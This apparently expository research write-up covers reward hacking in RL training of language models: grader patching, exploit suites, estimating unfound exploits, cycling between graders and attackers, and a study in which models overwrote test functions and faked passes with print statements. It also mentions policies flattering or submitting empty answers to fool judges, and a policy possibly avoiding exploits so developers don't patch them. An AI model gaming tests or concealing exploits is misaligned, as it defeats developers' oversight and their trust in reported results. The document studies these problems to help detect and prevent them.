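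Suppose developers patch the grader against two families of exploits, padding and flattery, and hold back two others, invented citations and fake platform rules. Before the patches, the grader accepts 40% of the exploits in every family. Afterwards, it accepts 2% of the padded and flattering answers but 38% of the exploits in the held-back families. The patches worked against their targets but barely improved the grader's general robustness. Once developers patch against a held-back family, they need to replace it with a new one.

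Generated variants test whether a patch depends on the wording of an entry in the collection. For example, a language model can rewrite a flattering answer in twenty ways. The difference between the grader's error rates on the original and on the rewrites shows how narrow the patch was. Variants can also come from loops in which one agent attacks a grader and another repairs it.

A rewritten exploit may no longer be an exploit, so someone has to check that the expected verdicts still hold. Zhong and colleagues ran the original correct solution and an empty solution against each altered SWE-bench task. They discarded 8.8% of the versions with one wrong test and 3.4% of the versions with contradictory tests because one of these solutions still passed.

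Adding tests to the grader doesn't always help. When Zhao and colleagues let policies see some tests that combined features, the gap between visible and hidden pass rates fell from 35 points to 9 for a database but rose by 25 points for a compiler.

Developers should also date every entry and record when they collected the grader's training data. An entry added later can't have been in that data, so a much higher error rate on new entries than on old ones suggests that the grader has learned the old entries. This comparison works only if the new entries weren't found by attacking the current grader. The grader by definition accepts any exploit found that way, so its error rate on those entries would be 100% however robust it was. Exploits found against other graders avoid this problem. Dates also help developers compare saved versions of the grader to see whether an old exploit has returned.

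Even a well-maintained suite can mislead developers who watch only the trend in the exploit rate. Gabor and colleagues found that models that solved more problems tended to exploit fewer, and they warn that a falling rate on a fixed benchmark may mean that exploitation has moved to harder tasks.

### Estimating how many exploits nobody has found

Capture-recapture can give a rough count of a grader's unknown exploits. Ecologists use this method to estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and checking what share of a second catch is marked.

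Suppose two teams independently search the same frozen grader. One finds 40 exploits and the other finds 30, with 20 in common. The second team has found half of the first team's exploits. If it was equally likely to find any exploit, its 30 should also be about half of all those that exist, which makes 60. In general,

$$\hat N=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}=\frac{40\times 30}{20}=60,$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers found in each search and $m$ is the number found in both. The teams have found $40+30-20=50$ different exploits, so about 10 remain. Chance alone makes this imprecise. The standard error is about 5, so even if all the assumptions hold, anywhere from none to about 20 could remain.

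The larger problem is that the teams may share blind spots. Suppose the grader has 100 exploits and neither team can find 40 of them, perhaps because both use attackers that start from similar models. If the teams search the other 60 independently and find 40 and 30 of them, the expected overlap is still 20. The estimate is still 60, which implies that 10 exploits remain unfound, when 50 do. Two attackers that started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct would probably both have missed the "python" exploit.

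The estimate is also too low when some exploits are merely harder to find than others. If each team finds 80% of 40 easy exploits and 10% of 60 hard ones, each finds 38, with about 26 in common. The estimate is then about 55, although there are 100. The overlap is large because both teams find many of the same easy exploits, even though they miss most of the hard ones. Using different models, search methods and people for the two searches reduces this bias but is unlikely to remove it.

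The estimate can also be too high. If one team looks only for flattering phrases and the other only for formatting tricks, their lists will overlap little even if few exploits remain. The estimate also depends on what the teams count as the same exploit. If they treat different wordings of one trick as separate exploits and so find 10 matches instead of 20, the estimate doubles to 120. The teams should agree on how to group exploits into families before they compare lists.

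Planted exploits allow a similar estimate from a single search. If attackers find 8 of 10 planted exploits and 24 real ones, and the real ones are equally easy to find, there are about 30 real exploits in all, so about 6 are still unknown. If the real ones are harder to find, more than 6 remain.

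## Do patched exploits come back?

An exploit suite can show that an old exploit works again, but not why. There are three possible reasons, and each needs a different fix.

One reason a patched exploit can come back is that the grader has lost the patch. A neural grader uses the same weights for all its judgments, so retraining it to reject invented citations can undo what it had learned about flattery. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (2020) calls the equivalent fault in evolved programs "coevolutionary forgetting", where a program loses the ability to beat an earlier opponent. A grader written in ordinary code can also lose a patch, for example if someone rewrites a test file and leaves out a check.

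The exploit may also have changed form, so that the grader still blocks the original version but accepts a variant. The Go program KataGo failed in a similar way when attackers returned with a slightly different ring of stones.

The third possibility is that the policy has resumed a behaviour it had abandoned. Training usually makes a behaviour rare without removing it, so the behaviour can spread again once it earns more reward than the alternatives. This can happen because the grader has changed or because honest answers have started to earn less reward.

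### Replaying answers and restarting policies

To find out why a patched exploit came back, developers need saved copies of the graders, the policies and the exploiting answers. If a patch in round 2 stopped the grader from rewarding flattery, and the policy is flattering again in round 6, the developers can score the original flattering answers with the graders from both rounds.

If the round 2 grader rejects the original flattering answers and the round 6 grader accepts them, later training has undone the patch, because the answers are identical. If both graders reject them, the next step is to give the new flattering answers to the round 2 grader. If it accepts those, the patch never covered this form of flattery. If both graders accept the original answers, the patch never worked, and the policy must have stopped flattering for some other reason.

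It helps to replay matched honest answers alongside the patched exploits. A grader that has become more lenient overall will accept more answers of both kinds, which is a different problem from forgetting one patch.

Developers can measure how readily a policy would resume an exploit, which replaying answers doesn't show, by training it further without the patch. They take a policy saved just after the behaviour disappeared and continue training it against an unpatched grader, then train the original model against the same grader. If the saved policy starts flattering again after 20 steps and the original model takes 200, the saved policy had probably kept much of its tendency to flatter.

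Training can reinforce an exploit that the policy still uses only rarely. If a policy still flatters in one answer out of 100, a group of 16 answers has about a 15% chance of including a flattering one. At one in 100,000, the chance is about 0.016%.

One restart is not enough, because chance affects which exploits a policy finds. In an experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, training against a language-model judge collapsed in 5 of 10 runs that differed only in random seed.

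### Every grader against every attacker

The main way to study whether patched exploits come back is to test every saved grader against every saved attacker and put the results in a table. In the invented example below, attacker 1 trained against the original grader, and grader 1 is the version patched against attacker 1. Attacker 2 then trained against grader 1, and so on. Each cell gives the attack success rate.

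| | Attacker 1 (padding) | Attacker 2 (flattery) | Attacker 3 (invented citations) | Attacker 4 (fake rules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 | 5% | 80% | 50% | 55% |
| Grader 2 | 15% | 5% | 75% | 55% |
| Grader 3 | 35% | 15% | 5% | 70% |
| Grader 4 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 5% |

Developers who test each new grader only against the latest attacker see the diagonal, where every patch stops its target 95% of the time. The first column shows attacker 1's success rate rising from 5% to 60% as the grader is updated. Attacker 1 is frozen, so the rise must come from changes in the grader.

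Attacker 5 could therefore go back to padding. If the developers patch padding and the grader stops catching flattery instead, attacker 6 can go back to flattery. The loop could continue indefinitely, with 5% on the diagonal every time.

If the loop were making steady progress, the diagonal could be the same, but the last row might read 3%, 4%, 4% and 5%. In a longer table, steady progress keeps every cell below the diagonal low. Regular cycling produces bands of high values parallel to the diagonal, because each grader is weak against attackers from a fixed number of rounds earlier.

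A row's average can understate the problem. Grader 4's average attack success rate is about 26%, but a policy needs only one exploit that works, so the 60% matters more.

The cells above the diagonal show how graders perform against later attackers. Attacker 4 succeeds 55% of the time against both grader 1 and grader 2, so the patch against flattery gave no protection against fake rules. Its 70% success rate against grader 3 isn't comparable, because attacker 4 trained against that grader.

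For ordinary text answers, the table takes fairly little work to fill in. The attackers are frozen and their answers don't depend on which grader scores them, so developers can sample 200 answers from each attacker once and reuse them for every grader. The example needs 800 gold verdicts and 3,200 grader scores. With 200 answers, the standard error of a 60% success rate is about 3.5 percentage points. The padding result is clearly not noise, but a difference between 10% and 15% could be.

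The number of cells grows with the square of the number of rounds. *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures* (Miconi and Channon) sampled roughly every tenth of 500 generations, which cut the number of contests by a factor of 100. Sampling preserves long-term trends but can miss a patch that the grader loses and regains within a few rounds.

*Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2004) uses a test that needs less computation, called a dominance tournament. The first champion is dominant by default, and a later one becomes dominant only if it beats every previous dominant champion. Applied to graders, the test would add a version to the list only if it resists every attacker on a corresponding list. Grader 4 would fail because it doesn't resist attacker 1. As Miconi and Channon point out, the shorter record also discards a lot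 of information about what happened between dominant champions.

### The Red Queen

The table comes from evolutionary computing, where researchers breed programs by copying the best performers with random changes. In competitive coevolution, two populations, such as predators and prey, evolve against each other. As with GAN losses, the success rate can stay flat while both sides improve.

Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller addressed the measurement problem in *Tracking the Red Queen* (1995), working with simulated pursuers and evaders. They matched the best individual of each generation against the best opponents from all earlier generations and displayed the results as a shaded triangular grid. Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano later added opponents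 from future generations, which made the grid a full square.

Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, tested how well these grids detect cycling. They evolved two populations of 20 rock-paper-scissors players for 256 generations. Three numbers set how often each player chose each move. If one population played too much paper, the other evolved towards scissors, which then favoured rock in the first. The populations completed a cycle about every 40 generations, and the grid showed the expected bands.

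Cycles are rarely that regular. Irregular ones produce a patchwork of rectangles that Cartlidge and Bullock call tartan. Of the 22 published grids they found, ten were tartan, eight showed progress, four showed no progress, and none had regular bands. Some researchers had taken tartan patterns as evidence of cycling, but the patterns alone could not establish it, because random drift produces them too.

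Cartlidge and Bullock recommend also looking at what the players do. In their experiment, they marked each generation in which the best player strongly favoured a particular move. Developers could similarly record each policy's main exploit. If the exploits go from padding to flattery to citations and then repeat in that order, that is good evidence of a cycle, even if the table looks like a patchwork.

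According to Simione and Nolfi (2019), competitive coevolution usually led to cycling, in which populations repeatedly abandoned and rediscovered similar strategies. *Using coevolution and substitution of the fittest* (2022) explains that cycling is more likely when strategies beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

According to the same paper, disengagement is more likely when the contest favours one population. Disengagement happens when one side gets so far ahead that its opponents all do equally badly, so selection has no basis for choosing among them. An attacker that fails on every attempt stops improving for the same reason.

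Disengagement can make patched exploits more likely to return. Developers who find no successful attacks have no new exploits to add to the grader's training data, and later retraining for other purposes may erase old patches. Disengagement also makes the table harder to interpret, because an attacker that never learned to attack adds a column of low numbers that look just like a robust grader's results.

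### Training against stored opponents

The usual remedy for forgetting is to keep old opponents and continue training against them. In 1997, Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed a "hall of fame" that stores the best individual of every generation. Current individuals compete against opponents drawn from it at random.

Fictitious play is a similar idea from game theory, in which each player chooses the best reply to the mixture of the other's past moves. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who answers only the opponent's last move can cycle forever. If both players answer the full history, their moves still change, but each player ends up playing each move about a third of the time. League training applies the idea to neural networks by keeping a population of saved and still-learning players as opponents.

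The simplest way to keep a grader from forgetting old exploits is to retrain it on exploits from every round. If it starts rewarding flattery again, it makes errors on its own training data, and training will correct them. The replay buffer in *Adversarial Reward Auditing* keeps old data in use, as does pooling preference comparisons across rounds.

This protection weakens as the archive grows if developers draw attackers from it at random. If they have 50 stored attackers and retrain the grader against 10 of them each round, any particular attacker has a 33% chance of being left out of all of the next five rounds. If that attacker is the only example of an exploit, five rounds may be long enough for the grader to stop detecting it. Drawing separately from each family of exploits, or choosing the attackers that most often fool the current grader, would reduce the risk.

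An archive of stored opponents can't protect against exploits it doesn't contain. In the earlier example with four kinds of answer, no policy produced a garbled answer during training, so an archive of every answer from training wouldn't contain one. Retraining on that archive might happen to lower the score for garbled answers, but nothing in the data requires it.

Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, distinguish three kinds of progress. Local progress means doing better against current opponents, historical progress against past ones, and global progress against all possible ones. A hall of fame directly rewards historical progress. Global progress has to come from generalisation, and researchers can estimate it by testing against opponents from independent runs.

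A policy that beats its past opponents can still lose to new ones. Miconi and Channon describe an experiment by Nolfi and Floreano in which a hall of fame made individuals better at beating past opponents, but in some circumstances those individuals lost to ones that had evolved without it. Similarly, after nine rounds of co-training in Go, the program beat all its earlier attackers but, at a low search setting, usually lost to an attacker trained separately.

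Nolfi and Pagliuca compared four methods on simulated predator and prey robots, running each method ten times. In the final test, the best predators from every method faced the best prey from every method. A predator's score was the share of the time limit left when it caught its prey.

| Method | How it chooses opponents or changes | Predators' average score |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | Draws opponents at random from one stored history | 0.282 |
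| Maxsolve* | Removes weaker opponents from a large archive | 0.335 |
| Archive* | Draws from an archive that ten separate populations share | 0.415 |
| Generalist | Keeps changes only if they help against a wider set of opponents | 0.572 |

All four methods made global progress in the long run, and they ranked in the same order on the prey results. The difference between Archive and Maxsolve* could be due to chance, but Archive* was significantly better than Archive, probably because its ten populations provided more varied opponents.

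The Generalist method trains robots against 10 opponents at a time, without an archive. Every 20 generations, it tests the changed robots against all 80 opponents and keeps a changed robot only if it outperforms one of the worst existing robots on that wider test. It was the only method whose robots improved consistently from phase to phase; robots from the other methods sometimes got worse. Even so, one of its best predators spun in place when a particular prey moved back and forth.

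Developers could do the same with a grader by patching it against some attackers and accepting the patch only if the grader also does at least as well against the others. These results come from small neural networks that control robots, so it is unknown how much this would help a language-model grader.

### A retreat and a rebound

*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) is the clearest report of an exploit disappearing and returning in language-model training. Wu and Tang trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on medium and hard programming problems. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The models were also allowed to overwrite the function that ran the tests, though their instructions never suggested this.

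Many early answers overwrote the tests, but most of these attempts failed because the models' own programs couldn't pass the new tests. After about 10 training steps, the models mostly stopped doing this and tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success. After about 25 steps, they went back to overwriting the tests, this time with print statements that checked nothing. Both models followed this pattern with all five random seeds.

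By the end of training, Phi cheated on 99.9% of new problems when it could overwrite the tests, and Llama on 78.9%. When they couldn't overwrite the tests, Phi solved 1.2% of problems and Llama 1.9%, compared with 15.2% and 6.8% for versions that were never able to overwrite them during training.

Wu and Tang argue that cheating returned because honest work earned so little reward. On easier problems, Phi solved them honestly and never went back to cheating, but Llama did. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct answers could count towards each update. The lower the limit, the sooner cheating returned in both models.

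The advantage formula gives an exploit a larger advantage when fewer programs pass honestly. Suppose all 16 programs in a group compile and one of them passes by overwriting the tests. Its advantage is about 3.9 if no other program passes, but only about 0.9 if eight others pass honestly, and training reinforces those eight as strongly as the exploit. So training can begin to reinforce an exploit more strongly without any change to the grader, for example when developers move on to harder problems that fewer programs solve honestly.

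The experiments don't show how the models found the better way to cheat. Wu and Tang suggest that solving problems honestly taught the models what a passing answer needs. The models may instead have written a print statement by chance and been rewarded for it.

Nobody patched the tests during these runs, and overwriting them would have earned reward from the first step if the models had done it well. The study is therefore evidence that a policy can resume an abandoned exploit in a changed form, but not that a grader can lose a patch.

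The versions trained without access to the tests cheated on only 2.5% and 1.9% of problems when Wu and Tang later gave them access. But the same starting models learned to cheat on most problems when they had access throughout training. A low cheating rate in sampled answers may therefore be a poor guide to what further training would produce, which is a good reason to resume training from saved policies as well as sample from them.

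Few published training runs report recurrence. Gupta and Joshi list the training outcomes of 16 studies of flawed checkers, and Wu and Tang's is the only one they classify as a rebound. This doesn't show that recurrence is rare, because a patched exploit can't come back in a study that never patches its checker. Developers who do patch the grader would need to save old versions and test them against one another to find out whether exploits return.

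## Has the grader become robust, or has the policy stopped testing it?

Exploits can disappear from the training logs because the grader has started to score them low, or because the policy has stopped writing them. Reinforcement learning narrows what a policy produces even when the grader stays fixed, so the logs can be free of exploits while the grader is still weak.

Developers have already patched the grader against old exploits, so replaying those exploits can't show whether it has become robust. That depends on how the grader would score answers that the policy no longer writes and that nobody has saved.

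### How rewarded answers crowd out the rest

The probabilities that a language model gives to its possible answers add up to one, so when training makes one kind of answer more likely, the others become less likely. Suppose the policy in the earlier four-answer example gives honest answers half the time and a garbled answer, which still scores 0.95, once in a million samples. Training raises the share of honest answers to 99.9% and shrinks everything else in proportion. The garbled answer becomes 500 times rarer, at two in a billion. Developers would now need about 1.5 billion samples, up from three million, for a 95% chance of seeing one. The grader is exactly as weak as before. (In a real network, answers share weights, so a particular rare answer may shrink by more or less than this.)

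There are no garbled answers to label, so the grader's training data contains none. The narrowing also compounds. *ENVS* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, points out that each update draws its samples from a policy that earlier updates have already narrowed.

An optimiser that could see every possible answer would behave differently. If training subtracts a KL penalty with weight $\beta$, the best policy is

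$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $r(y)$ is the grader's score for answer $y$. Suppose the starting model writes a million honest answers, each scoring 0.7, for every garbled one. With $\beta=0.04$, the best policy writes one garbled answer for about every 1,900 honest ones. With $\beta=0.01$, garbled answers outnumber honest ones by about 72,000 to one. Real training can't get there until it happens to sample some garbled answers, so their absence may only mean that the run drew too few samples.

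The same formula implies that two equally rewarded answers keep the relative odds they had in the starting model. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in small transformers at commonly used penalty weights in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*. Without the penalty, the trained models settled on a single token from each equally rewarded set. They note that most current recipes set the penalty to zero. A policy trained that way could by chance drop an exploit that earns the same reward as honest work.

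The equivalent failure in GANs is called mode collapse, as when a generator produces only cats. The real data still contain the missing kinds of image, so the discriminator keeps learning about them, and a generator that produced one would score well. In co-training, however, the answers that a policy drops also disappear from the grader's new data. The objectives differ too. A GAN is supposed to match the data, so mode collapse is a failure, but maximising average reward does not require a policy to stay varied. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this objective itself causes the narrowing.

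### How far policies narrow

Researchers usually track narrowing by measuring the policy's entropy. This is the average, over positions in an answer, of $-\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$, where $p(a)$ is the probability the policy gives to token $a$ at that position. A value near zero means that the policy gives almost all the probability to one token at almost every position.

Entropy often falls quickly. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) covers eleven models trained without a KL penalty. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of training, their entropy fell by 73% and they made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. The relation between performance $R$ and entropy $H$ fitted the curve $R=-a\,e^{H}+b$, where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants.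 On that curve, performance reaches its ceiling, $b-a$, when entropy reaches zero.

A policy that has run out of variety can therefore look as if it has converged. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) calls entropy an important metric for monitoring convergence, and says that a policy with entropy near zero is hard to update further. In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), a policy trained with group relative policy optimisation lost most of its entropy in about 175 steps, and its test score levelled off at about the same time. Another policy, trained with a method that kept entropy stable, continued to improve, so the first policy had levelled off while there was still more to learn.

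Training doesn't inevitably narrow a policy's outputs. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) held entropy near its starting level, and accuracy on a maths contest still rose, ending higher than without the control. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that some newer variants of group relative policy optimisation preserve entropy better than the original.

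Comparing success on one attempt with success over many can also reveal narrowing. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained a model on maths problems and saw pass@1 rise from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, made similar comparisons with far more attempts. The table shows some of their results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

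| Task | Attempts per question | Solved before training | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 1 | 12% | 96% |
| Hard graph colouring | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Counting animals' legs | 1 | 4% | 28% |
| Counting animals' legs | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |
| AIME 2024 maths contest | 8,192 | 93.3% | 83.3% |

Across all the benchmarks, a later version of the model could no longer solve 175 questions that the starting model could, and it could solve 48 that the starting model couldn't. Training isn't meant to remove correct answers, and a correct grader would have rewarded the lost solutions in full. An exploit that the grader would still reward could presumably disappear in the same way, though these studies counted only correct answers.

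Different models also tend to give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared more than 70 language models on open-ended requests and found that models from different families sometimes shared whole phrases. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) put the average similarity at 0.857 for answers from the same model and 0.750 for answers from different models. Researchers dispute how much of this similarity reflects shared ideas. According to *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), 20–32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas passed the original study's similarity threshold of 0.8 simply because they answered the same prompt.

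### Removed, or only rarer?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can create and destroy behaviours or only change how often they appear. The answer affects whether an exploit that has disappeared can return and where to look for it.

As Wu and colleagues point out, a language model normally gives every token a positive probability, so training doesn't reduce any answer's probability to zero. In practice, though, an answer that appears once in a trillion samples won't be seen until something makes it more likely.

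Yue and colleagues argue that current training mostly reweights what the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) can already do. On one maths contest, the base model, given enough attempts, solved nearly all the problems that their trained model solved. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school maths problems that a model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

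Other experiments contradict this as a general rule. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model solved none of a family of programming puzzles in 128 attempts at each, yet solved every test puzzle after training in stages. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that the 7-billion-parameter base model overtook its trained version on a maths contest, but the 32-billion-parameter base model never did.

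*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a plausible reconciliation. In its controlled tests, training added new abilities only when pretraining had covered the task thinly and the training problems were just beyond what the model could already do. If exploits behave the same way, sampling the base model would reveal many exploits that training could amplify but miss those that a policy can only reach in stages.

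Training can stop a network from using information without erasing it. Li and colleagues trained small models on artificial sequences, then rewarded them for decisions that ignored part of what they had learned. The ignored information usually remained readable from the network's activations even when it no longer affected decisions. Erasing it took 50,000 steps of training with heavy weight decay, which shrinks weights that the training objective doesn't maintain, and worked only for information that neither the reward nor next-token prediction needed. Knowledge of an exploit in a large model may behave differently, but the result makes it risky to assume that training has erased it.

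Lost abilities can also return within a single run. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), one policy's pass@10 dropped from 0.527 at step 50 to 0.176 at step 200, then recovered to 0.331 by step 400.

### Errors that only some policies reach

In Gupta and Joshi's terms, an exploitable error harms training only if the policy can reach its trigger, the feature of an answer that causes the grader to err. The "python" checker ruined one model and not another because only the first could reach the trigger.

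Egashira and colleagues identified two quantities that help predict what happens. One is how often the trigger appears at the start of training, and the other is its conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would have if an exact checker scored them. In a group of two right and two wrong answers, the right ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If the trigger appears only in a wrong answer, its conditional advantage is −1.

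They built checkers that wrongly accepted any answer containing a particular three-token phrase, and repeated the experiment with many phrases. Among phrases with a negative conditional advantage, common ones led to collapse, while rare ones became even rarer in the policy's answers and did no harm. At the end of the runs with these rare phrases, the checker would still have accepted any answer containing the phrase.

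Whether a policy finds a flaw in its grader also depends partly on chance. In the earlier experiment where five of ten seeds collapsed, the collapsed policies had mostly learned to submit empty answers, which the judge accepted. Anyone who had run only one of the other five seeds might have thought the judge was sound. Gupta and Joshi also describe a study that planted eight biases in judges. Policies began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two.

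Models also differ in how readily they learn to cheat. In another study from the survey, only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. Researchers then primed six models with example solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two Qwen models began to cheat within 100 steps, but Llama-3.1-8B still did not.

A patched grader can look more robust than it is. The most direct evidence comes from judges that researchers fine-tuned to reject known trigger tokens. Average false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, and the patch prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without it. But a new search found tokens that fooled the patched judges 8.75% to 31% of the time. The patch improved the judges, but they were less robust than the training runs suggested.

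Narrow behaviour might also be strategic, if a policy avoids an exploit during training because using it would lead developers to patch it.

### Measuring how much the policy still tries

Developers can convert entropy into an effective number of behaviours by raising 2 to the power of the entropy in bits, as *ENVS* does for its agents' actions. A policy that gives four kinds of answer equally often has an entropy of 2 bits and an effective number of 4. If it gives one kind 97% of the time and each of the other three 1% of the time, its entropy is about 0.24 bits and its effective number is about 1.2.

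A model can vary its wording more during training while its answers become less varied, so it matters whether entropy is measured over tokens or final answers. In one of the comparisons by Wu and colleagues, average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 during training while the entropy of the final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. Gupta and Joshi advise against relying on entropy at all as a sign of healthy training.

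Counting clusters of behaviour is closer to what developers need. They can group a sample of answers by similarity, or have a language model label each one, then count the groups. Grouping answers by how they earned their score, for example by padding, flattery or a correct solution, works better here because a similarity threshold such as 0.8 would merge many answers that differ in substance.

A cluster count leaves out whatever the sample missed. The Good–Turing estimator, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and which also carries Alan Turing's name, estimates the probability that the next answer will belong to a cluster that hasn't appeared yet:

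$$\hat M=\frac{N_1}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of samples and $N_1$ is the number of clusters that appeared exactly once. If 1,000 samples contain two such clusters, the estimate is 2/1,000, or 0.2%.

With so few single appearances, the estimate is rough, and chance could easily have produced none or four. A general bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) is looser still. Under that bound, the chance that the unseen probability exceeds its expected value by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $e^{-\varepsilon^2 n}$, where $n$ is the number of samples. Setting this limit to 5% gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 5.5 percentage points for 1,000 samples, and reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.2 points takes about 750,000 samples. Typical errors are much smaller than this worst case.

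The samples should also be independent. *Just Wing It* (2024) explains that when each item in a sequence depends on the last, the estimator is only known to work under restrictive conditions. Developers should therefore draw a new prompt for each sample and take every sample from one frozen checkpoint, because the policy changes between training steps.

Even a perfect estimate would describe only the policy's own narrow distribution. Given the same prompts, the base model might produce 80 clusters that appear once in 1,000 samples, which would put its unseen share at 8%. The grader's errors could be in any of those clusters, and the policy's 0.2% figure doesn't cover them. An unseen share of 0.2% isn't negligible during training either. Egashira and colleagues used 256 answers per step for 500 steps, or 128,000 in all. If 0.2% of those were of an unseen kind, there would be about 256 of them,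 and a single one with a high score could be enough for an exploit to start spreading.

### Tests that separate the two explanations

To find out which explanation is right, developers can freeze the grader, make the policy's behaviour more varied, and compare the grader's scores with a gold reward.

| Test against the frozen grader | If the grader is robust | If the policy has stopped testing it |
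|---|---|---|
| Sample the policy at a higher temperature | Unusual answers appear, and poor ones score low | Some poor answers score high |
| Train again from the base model | Grader and gold scores rise together | In some runs, the grader's score rises and the gold score falls |
| Train a policy from another model family | Grader and gold scores rise together | The new policy finds an exploit that the old one never wrote |
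| Reward novelty | New kinds of answer appear, and the high scorers are good | New kinds of answer appear, and some high scorers are poor |

Raising the temperature is the easiest test to run because it needs no training. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so they sum to one. At a temperature of 2, a token with a probability of one in a million can reach at most about one in a thousand. An exploit that needs two such tokens in a row can still reach only about one in a million, and at that temperature much of the text may be nonsense.

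Yue and colleagues raised their trained model's temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's. Given many attempts at each problem, it then solved slightly more than before, but still fewer than the base model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites a similar finding that temperature can't recover diversity lost in training. So an exploit found by sampling the policy at high temperature shows that the grader still has a flaw, but finding none is only weak evidence that the grader is robust.

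Developers can undo the narrowing by going back to the base model. They can first score a large sample of its answers with the frozen grader, then train several copies of the model against that grader to find exploits that take many steps to develop. One run isn't enough, because a single seed can miss an exploit.

Switching model families can reveal exploits that no descendant of the original base model would write. But different models give similar answers, so one new family may add less variety than developers expect. The choice of family also matters, since a grader would look better if developers replaced a Qwen policy with a Llama model that rarely cheats. A larger model isn't necessarily more varied either. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) finds that the loss of variety in meaning can get worse with scale. Published evidence on switching families is limited,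 because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model.

Rewarding novelty makes the policy search for new kinds of answers on its own. *PRISM* (2026) lists several methods, including rewards for rare outcomes and bonuses based on how often something has appeared. For example, developers could add $0.2/\sqrt{n}$ to the score of an answer whose cluster has appeared $n$ times. An honest answer that scores 0.7 and whose cluster has appeared 400 times would earn 0.71, while an answer that scores 0.6 and is the first in its cluster would earn 0.8. When developers look for exploits afterwards, they should use the grader's score without the bonus, because the bonus would make every new answer look overrated.

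A single confirmed exploit shows that the grader isn't robust. A clean result is stronger evidence of robustness the more likely the test was to find an exploit if one existed. If developers initially think the grader is equally likely to be robust or weak, a clean result from a test that would catch a weak grader 80% of the time raises the probability that it is robust to about 83%. With a test that would catch one only 10% of the time, the probability rises to about 53%. Developers can partly check how likely the test was to catch a weak grader by measuring the variety of the test answers. If the number of clusters and the Good–Turing estimate are no higher than in ordinary training, the test has mostly given the grader answers it had already scored.

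## What did repeated retraining of reward models on fresh labels achieve?

In iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers repeatedly retrain a reward model on fresh comparisons of the latest policy's answers. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes the usual version, which pools the comparisons from all rounds and relies on the policy's randomness to produce new kinds of answers.

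The reward model learns to give each answer a score $r$, and the difference between two scores predicts which answer people will prefer. In the standard formula, the probability that they prefer answer $A$ to answer $B$ is $1/(1+e^{r(B)-r(A)})$, so an answer that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance.

### Early rounds at Anthropic and Meta

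Bai, Jones and colleagues adopted the loop at Anthropic because their reward models became less reliable at high scores (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). They had split their comparisons into halves, trained a separate reward model on each half, and trained policies against one of the two. Both models gave similar scores early in training, but later the model not used to train the policy gave lower scores. The researchers suspected that their reward models had been trained on too few very good answers, which the newest policies could supply.

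Crowdworkers compared answers from several saved policies at once, partly to offset the loss of variety during training. The researchers mixed these comparisons with the old ones, trained new reward models, and trained new policies against them instead of continuing to train the old policies.

The best evidence is a controlled comparison of two policies with 52 billion parameters. One policy's reward model learned from about 44,000 comparisons of answers, mostly from early models. The other's learned from the same number, with a third from the early models, a third from answers picked as the best of several, and a third from policies trained in the loop. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The amount of data can't explain that preference, but the experiment doesn't separate the loop's effect from that of the picked answers.

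The loop did not close the gap between the reward model's predictions and crowdworkers' ratings. The final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of comparisons between early models' answers, 70% between picked answers and 67% between answers from the loop. Bai and colleagues interpreted the decline as a sign that good answers are harder to tell apart. The decline also means the reward model was least accurate on the answers most like those it would have to score next.

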